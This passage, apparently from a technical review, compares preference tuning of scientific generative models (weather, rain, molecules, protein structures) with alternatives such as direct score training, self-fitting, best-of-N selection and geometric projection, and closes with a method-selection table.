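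Close pairs are the most likely to cause displacement, since their outputs are the most alike. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a public set of ranked answers into three groups by the gap between the two ratings, and trained a language model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The model performed worse when trained on pairs with smaller gaps. Removing the close pairs would discard useful data, so Pang and colleagues instead trained on the higher-rated answers from those pairs with an ordinary supervised loss, and the model improved.

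For a scientific model, this is a second reason to require a minimum gap between the candidates in a DPO pair, besides the risk of wrong labels. If the true answer is known, a team can also improve on Pang and colleagues' approach by using that answer as the supervised target for close pairs, instead of the slightly better of two imperfect candidates.

### Accuracy before and after tuning

The next table compares ordinary measures of error before and after tuning, and lower is better for all of them. The "before" model is the refiner for ReAl, which isolates the effect of the alignment step, and the guided model for AlignPre.

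| Model and task | What the tuning rewarded | Measure of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAl, Controlled Cylinder | Low squared error in block 5 | RMSE in block 10 | 0.0331 | 0.0273 |
| FlowDPO, MP-20 crystals | Closeness to the true structure | Position error of matches | 0.0621 | 0.0606 |
| FlowDPO, antibody loop H3 | Closeness to the true structure | Position error (Å) | 3.66 | 3.32 |
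| EPO, four-amino-acid chains, pairs | Low energy | Difference from simulated bond rotations | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| WeatherCraft, land | Overlap with temperature extremes | Air temperature error (K) | 3.344 | 3.386 |
| WeatherCraft, ocean | Overlap with warm extremes | Sea surface temperature error (°C) | 0.3849 | 0.3864 |
| AlignPre, SEVIR 1 hour | Event score, without ranking | CRPS | 5.166 | 5.355 |
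| SynCast, SEVIR | Low FAR, then high CSI | CRPS | Not in the comparison | 0.0460 |

Error fell when the reward measured distance from the truth, and rose by between 0.4% and 4% when the reward was something else. This pattern is worth checking, but there are too few models to call it a rule, and ReAl's supervised anchor may account for part of its gain. FlowDPO's gain on crystals may be slightly larger than it looks, because the position error covers only structures that match the true crystal. Tuning added matches that the fitted model had missed, and these were probably less precise than the rest, which would raise the measured error.

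Two forecasting systems outside the table fit the pattern. *CastFlow* (2026) describes a language model that uses supervised training and GRPO to learn to predict time series. Its reward includes numerical accuracy, and leaving out either stage increased the error. *Tyche* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a weather model directly on CRPS, without ranking, improved CRPS and RMSE in ten-day forecasts.

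A model can also improve at individual grid cells and get worse over larger areas. In SynCast, Xu and colleagues applied their two-stage tuning to PreDiff, an existing rain model. On the SEVIR data, tuning raised PreDiff's CSI for single cells from 0.248 to 0.258. But when they averaged the rain over blocks of 16 by 16 cells before scoring, CSI fell from 0.306 to 0.294. Tuning therefore made PreDiff worse at predicting which areas would get heavy rain on average. This did not happen on the French or Hong Kong data. The false-alarm ratio on SEVIR improved from 0.590 to 0.577. The paper lists this as a 5.31% improvement, but it is 2.2%.

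### Calibration

Probabilities can lose accuracy as well. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. For a model that draws samples, the forecast probability is the share of samples that contain the event.

Tuning on event scores pushes a model away from calibrated probabilities. With the 15% threshold from the WeatherCraft example, a model tuned to the optimum would predict a heatwave in every sample, both for a cell with a 20% chance of one and for a cell with a 90% chance. A later statistical correction could lower both forecasts from 100% to something more realistic, but it couldn't recover the difference between the two cells. WeatherCraft was tuned only briefly, so it probably moved only a little way towards this extreme.

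AlignPre's CRPS gives some evidence of lost accuracy, but may understate it. Yu and colleagues computed the score from four samples and included the zero distance between each sample and itself, so the score counts only three quarters of the model's spread. The fair version of CRPS corrects for this. If tuning narrowed the forecasts, the fair score would have worsened by more than the published one. The difference between the two is probably small, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model preserved most of the spread.

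A model's event scores can also improve while it still makes large errors in the amount of rain. On the 100-minute SEVIR task, AlignPre's CSI for the most intense rain rose from 0.055 for the unguided fitted model to 0.073 for the tuned one. But the area where the tuned model predicted such rain was only 24% of the area the radar observed. Deterministic models did far worse, at 1–5%, and some predicted no such rain for most forecast times.

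### Keeping a supervised anchor

In the one-number example, a supervised anchor adds $\alpha(\mu-10)^2/2$ to the DPO loss. DPO's upward push weakens as $\mu$ rises, while the anchor's pull towards 10 grows with the distance. For $\beta = 1$, the combined loss is lowest at these means:

| Anchor weight $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mean | 21.2 | 12.2 | 10.55 | 10.08 |

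Even a small anchor removes most of the overshoot because it restores information about the true values, which the labels lack. Anchoring therefore needs ground truth, so a team that tunes a generator of new molecules can anchor it only on known molecules.

Evidence that anchors help scientific models is indirect, because the published tests of ReAl and FitzRoy don't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the reward. The best support is still the reduced "alignment tax" in Ouyang and colleagues' language models.

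A penalty for moving away from the reference model can stand in for ground truth when there is none, but it preserves the fitted model's errors as well as its strengths. The penalty also has to cover everything the update changes. AlignPre produces a forecast in ten sampling steps. When Yu and colleagues let the event score adjust all ten steps but applied the penalty only to the last, event scores improved while the forecast maps looked steadily less like real ones. Restricting both to the last step avoided most of this degradation and took about a quarter of the computation needed to apply both to every step.

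### Freezing parts of the model

ReAl freezes its regressor, so the preference stage can't change the large-scale prediction. If the refiner's correction has size at most $c$, the final error can exceed the regressor's error by at most $c$. Freezing the regressor doesn't limit $c$ itself, because DPO could make a correction overshoot just as it does a whole forecast. An anchor or a penalty is also needed to limit $c$. Every version of ReAl freezes the regressor, so there is no direct test of how much freezing contributes.

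In WeatherCraft, Li and colleagues instead freeze the tokenizer and the decoder during tuning, so each combination of tokens still stands for the same weather map. Tuning can make the model produce the wrong tokens, but it can't change the temperatures they represent.

Yu and colleagues see a disadvantage in freezing the decoder, because the preference stage then can't correct a decoder that makes heavy rain too weak. They applied their event-score tuning to three generators and got the best results with AlignPre, which has no separate decoder. The other two models differ from AlignPre in other ways too, so their decoders may not be why they did worse. Freezing the decoder seems safer if its values are already accurate, but a poor choice if the tuning is meant to correct them.

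### Small learning rates

Teams nearly always use a lower learning rate in the preference stage than in fitting. SynCast uses a hundredth of the fitting rate, and AlignPre uses a tenth. A lower rate makes it easier to stop at a good point, but it does not move the loss's minimum. In the one-number example, training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps to reach 10, and then continues towards 21.2. Fu and colleagues used a rate of only $10^{-8}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the error on the preferred images still rose within 2,000 steps.

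## Alternatives to a preference stage, and when each is worth its cost

A preference stage uses a score indirectly, by turning it into pairs or advantages that are then used to change the model's output probabilities. Simpler methods can sometimes produce the same gain. A team can differentiate the score, fit the model to its own best outputs, generate several outputs each time the model is used and pick the best, or repair faulty outputs with a formula.

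### Training directly on the score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) changes smoothly with the forecast, so a program can calculate how to adjust each parameter to improve the score. But WeatherCraft builds forecasts from discrete tokens. A tiny change in a parameter almost always leaves the chosen token the same, so the derivative is zero and can't be used to adjust the parameter.

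Li and colleagues get around this with straight-through Gumbel-softmax sampling. Suppose one token stands for 6 mm of rain and another for 10 mm. The network gives each token a number, the program adds random noise to both, and the token with the larger total wins. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Let $a$ be 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and let $p$ be the softmax of the noisy totals, for example 0.7 and 0.3. The program then uses

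$$\tilde a = a + p - \mathrm{sg}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that it treats as constant when differentiating. The two copies of $p$ cancel in value, so the forecast contains a real token. But the derivative is that of $p$, which changes smoothly.

Li and colleagues note that this gradient is biased. Suppose the score is the absolute error and the model draws 6 and 10 equally often. If the truth is 12, raising the value would reduce the error at both tokens, so the gradient correctly shifts probability towards 10. If the truth is 7, raising the value would reduce the error at 6 but increase it at 10. The two slopes cancel on average, so the gradient doesn't shift probability towards 6, even though 6 is closer to the truth. The bias should matter less when neighbouring tokens stand for similar values.

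They first tuned WeatherCraft on one-day forecasts for 500 updates, then on two-day forecasts for another 625. Lower is better for both measures.

| | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair-CRPS** | | | | |
| Fitted model | 0.0602 | 0.1526 | 0.2252 | 0.2476 |
| After one-day tuning | 0.0582 | 0.1457 | 0.2197 | 0.2436 |
| After two-day tuning | 0.0584 | 0.1441 | 0.2181 | 0.2421 |
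| **RMSE of the eight-sample average** | | | | |
| Fitted model | 0.1453 | 0.3721 | 0.5474 | 0.5967 |
| After two-day tuning | 0.1446 | 0.3618 | 0.5385 | 0.5906 |

At day 15, CRPS was 2.2% better and the error of the average was 1.0% lower, although training never went beyond day 2. The tuned model came within 1% of GenCast's score of 0.2400. Li and colleagues did not run a comparison with the same number of extra likelihood updates. But they had already chosen the fitted checkpoint by its likelihood on validation data, so more ordinary fitting would probably have added little.

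The critical success index gives no useful gradient, which is one reason Li and colleagues used GRPO for it. Replacing its threshold with a smooth curve, as AlignPre does, provides a gradient but creates a new proxy. If a heatwave starts at 30 °C and the curve is $1/(1+e^{30-T})$, a cell at 29 °C counts as 0.27 of a heatwave cell. Four such cells count as slightly more than one full heatwave cell, although none of them is in a heatwave.

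A coupled simulator causes a different problem, which is the memory or computation needed to get derivatives. To tune WeatherCraft on ocean temperatures, the program would have to carry derivatives back through the ocean model and up to ten days of weather, storing the intermediate states or recomputing them. Even the two-day CRPS tuning recomputed some intermediate states to save memory.

### Fitting the model to its own best outputs

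A team can also keep the model's best outputs and train on them with an ordinary fitting loss. *BeamVQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does this with regression models for fluids and weather. To get different candidates from a regressor, it compresses the prediction into a list of numbers and compares it with a codebook of 1,024 stored lists. It then decodes the 5 or 10 nearest entries, rather than only the nearest, into separate forecasts.

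For a longer forecast, the program uses beam search. It extends each of $K$ candidates in $K$ ways, scores the $K^2$ results and keeps the best $K$. With five candidates and 100 time steps, it computes about 2,500 states. Predicting ten frames at a time reduces this to 250. During training, the program adds high-scoring forecasts to the training set and continues fitting.

The scores in this version measure physical properties, such as whether the flow of an incompressible fluid has zero divergence, meaning that no fluid appears or disappears. Such a score isn't enough to identify the right forecast, because a motionless fluid also has zero divergence. BeamVQ therefore keeps the original data in the training set as supervised examples, so that the model's forecasts stay close to the data.

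A later version by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) scores the training candidates against ground truth. It trains the regressor towards the average of the best candidates and also reduces the best candidate's squared error. This is the strict case because the regressor itself changes, but a fitting loss replaces the preference update.

Both versions of the BeamVQ paper report that the method reduced mean squared error on each of five benchmarks, by an average of 19% to 39% across ten kinds of network. One entry casts some doubt on these averages. In the 2024 version, BeamVQ raised the error of a ResNet on a convection benchmark from 0.1599 to 0.2561. The 2025 version lists the error with BeamVQ as 0.1283 instead, but still reports an average improvement of 18.97% on that benchmark. That figure fits the 2024 entries, which average about 19%, but the 2025 entries average about 27%.

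The tests of individual components are more informative. Wu and colleagues used a Fourier neural operator on a turbulence benchmark:

| Version | Mean squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regressor alone | 0.2237 | 0% |
| Codebook only | 0.1872 | 30% |
| Retraining, but no beam search | 0.1207 | 84% |
| Beam search, but no retraining | 0.1118 | 91% |
| Complete system | 0.1005 | 100% |

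Retraining and beam search each achieve most of the gain on their own, so a team with a usable score at forecast time might not need to retrain. Such a score is hard to get in forecasting. A program can check divergence without knowing the future, but it can't calculate a critical success index until the weather has happened.

Fitting to winners is less likely to overshoot than DPO. In the example with a mean of 8 and a true value of 10, the closest of four samples is about 9 on average, so one round of retraining moves the mean to about 9. With fresh samples in each round, the mean approaches 10, because predictions far above 10 lose to closer ones.

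However, the spread shrinks quickly. If a model learns the distribution of the best of $N$ samples exactly, taking the best of $N$ again is equivalent to taking the best of $N^2$ from the original model. Five rounds with four candidates each therefore amount to picking the best of 1,024. Mixing in the original data slows this narrowing.

### Choosing the best output at each use

Best-of-$N$ sampling, which Gao and colleagues also tested, keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ outputs without any retraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that one can still measure its KL divergence from the original model, although the model itself doesn't change. If no two outputs have the same score, the divergence is

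$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.4 for ten samples and 3.6 for 100.

Selecting the best of $N$ samples also limits reward hacking, because it can make an output at most $N$ times as likely as before. In the earlier example, a learned potential greatly overrated one crystal in 1,000, and tuning raised the share of overrated crystals in the output from 0.1% to 96%. The best of 10 samples would be an overrated crystal only 1% of the time. This rises to 9.5% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000, so a flawed score is still dangerous in a large search.

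*BoKDiff* compares selection with retraining in a generator of drug molecules. Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Yazdani-Jahromi and Ozmen Garibay (2025) drew ten molecules for each protein and scored them for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and docking. They then retrained the generator on the best molecules for 1,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original fitting. Retraining raised the success rate from 24.5% to 26%, while selecting the best molecule without retraining gave more than 35%. Both results depend on calculated properties that also guided the selection.

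The drawback of selection is that candidates must be scored every time the model is used. In *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026), generating 128 molecules and picking one with a learned predictor took 0.55 seconds on a single GPU. If each score took a minute, the same selection would take over two hours without parallel processing. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) describes searches of up to 51,200 designs, with a structure-prediction network evaluating each one.

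A preference stage can reduce the number of samples each search needs. In *Mol-MoE* (2025), a molecule generator tuned by reinforcement learning found equally good compounds with about a tenth of the samples. Suppose that means 100 samples per search instead of 1,000, and that tuning required 100,000 scores. Each search then saves 900 scores, so it takes about 111 searches to save as many scores as tuning used. Tuning is worthwhile for a team that will search repeatedly for the same property, but not for one that needs a single molecule.

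Tuning can also make a large search less effective by reducing the spread of output quality. The next table gives the average true quality of the selected output, assuming normal distributions. The fitted model's outputs have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tuned model's outputs have a higher average of 1, but a standard deviation of only 0.3. The noisy scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1.

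| Samples | Fitted model | Fitted model, noisy scorer | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.97 |

The tuned model is better for small searches, but the fitted model overtakes it at around nine samples. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) found this problem in protein language models, where ordinary reinforcement learning made outputs too narrow for a large search. Models trained to maximize the best score in a group did worse with one sample but better with many.

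The number of samples an untuned model needs to match a tuned one varies enormously between tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) cites results from mathematics in which 100 to 1,000 samples were enough. For programs that draw pictures, it estimates that between a million and 100 million would be needed, although this figure is extrapolated from a fitted line. If a task needs that many samples, selection alone is impractical.

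### Correcting outputs with a formula

A program can detect and repair some faults without a search. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict how proteins, drugs and other molecules fit together. They generate atom positions directly, and their training includes few terms that enforce valid chemistry, so chains sometimes overlap and small molecules have distorted bonds. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 produced no physically valid structure in five attempts for 26% of targets from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest.

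Checking accuracy requires an experimental structure, but checking validity requires only known facts such as atomic radii and bond lengths. One method uses these facts to correct the structure while the model is still generating it. For atoms in different chains, the smallest allowed distance is 85% of the sum of their radii. Two carbon atoms, each with a radius of 1.7 ångströms, must therefore be at least 2.89 ångströms apart. If they are 2.5 ångströms apart, moving each one 0.195 ångströms away from the other removes the overlap. A second correction repairs bond lengths, bond angles, the flatness of rings and the left- or right-handed arrangement of atoms in small molecules. Each pass can move an atom by at most 0.45 ångströms.

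The model generates a structure in 200 steps, and most of the early steps add noise that wipes out such small corrections, so the program waits until the last 40 steps to apply them. In tests on four targets with many overlaps, the model undid about 92% of each correction in its next prediction, but the remaining 8% added up. By the end, overlap in the model's own predictions had fallen by 80%, compared with a 12% rise without corrections.

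Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues tested the method on two publicly available models, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3. Validity is the share of targets counted as valid using the best of five samples. LDDT measures how closely distances between nearby atoms match those in the experimental structure, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and test set | Validity before | Validity after | LDDT before | LDDT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
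| Boltz-2, CASP15 | 69.7% | 100% | 0.457 | 0.456 |
| Boltz-2, PoseBusters single proteins | 94.8% | 100% | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Boltz-2, Boltz validity set | 60.8% | 100% | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| OpenFold-3, CASP15 | 81.8% | 100% | 0.440 | 0.440 |

Both models reached 100% validity on all five test sets, with almost no change in accuracy. Running time stayed within 3.5% of the original. An existing alternative, which steers Boltz-2 with physical penalties and extra samples, took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the base model and ran out of memory on nine targets.

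Correcting finished structures worked less well. On 134 targets for which Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid sample, a single correction at the end gave 22% validity. Repeating the correction raised validity to 90% but lowered LDDT from 0.81 to 0.79. During generation, the model can adjust the surrounding atoms after each correction, which it can't do once the structure is complete.

The 100% figure covers only the rules that the method enforces, which exclude, for example, strain from twisted bonds and the geometry of the protein backbone. Separate checks of covalent geometry and atomic packing found almost no damage, so it's unlikely that the method simply moved the faults elsewhere. But repairing a drug's bonds won't correct its position if it was placed in the wrong part of a protein.

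For faults like these, projection is a better first choice than preference tuning because it needs no training and barely changes the prediction. It could also follow a preference stage, for example to repair some of the invalid molecules that tuning can produce.

### When preference tuning adds little

Some of the preference stages described earlier brought no clear gain, including EPO's tuning on pairs and the tuning of one of Ghosh and colleagues' three alloy models. Teams are probably less likely to publish failed tuning runs than successful ones, so such results may be more common in practice than in published papers.

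*From Supervision to Exploration* (2025) compared two protein language models, three reinforcement learning algorithms and four design tasks. Tuning made high-reward proteins easier to sample but reduced diversity and the range of solutions the models covered. The results depended on the strength of the starting model, the accuracy of the reward and the difficulty of the task. If tuning mainly raises the probability of good outputs the model can already produce, best-of-$N$ sampling may find them without changing the model.

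Drawing several samples and choosing the best one only works if the scorer can recognize correct answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that drawing more samples makes a correct answer more likely to be available but doesn't ensure that the scorer will choose it.

### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for common cases.

| Task | Is the score differentiable? | Is there ground truth? | Is an independent check possible? | Cost of a scored sample | Suggested method |
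|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce known geometric rules | Not required | Not required | Yes, for accuracy and other physical properties | Low | Projection during generation |
| Improve a distribution of forecasts | Yes, with CRPS | Yes, for past dates | Yes, with rank histograms and whole-map tests | Moderate for short rollouts | Direct training on the score |
| Improve forecasts of threshold events | No, unless smoothed | Yes, for past dates | Yes, with calibration and ordinary error | Low enough for repeated rollouts | GRPO with a supervised anchor |
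| Improve a regressor without a preference loss | Not required | Yes | Yes, on held-out data | Low | Select and retrain, keeping the original data |
| Find a few new molecules or materials | Usually no | No | Yes | Affordable at each use | Best-of-$N$, followed by checks on the winners |
| Search repeatedly for the same property | Usually no | No | Yes | Too high for a large search each time | Preference stage with regular checks, then a smaller best-of-$N$ search |
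| Optimize a proxy that nobody can check | Either | No | No | Any | Keep the fitted model and collect measurements first |
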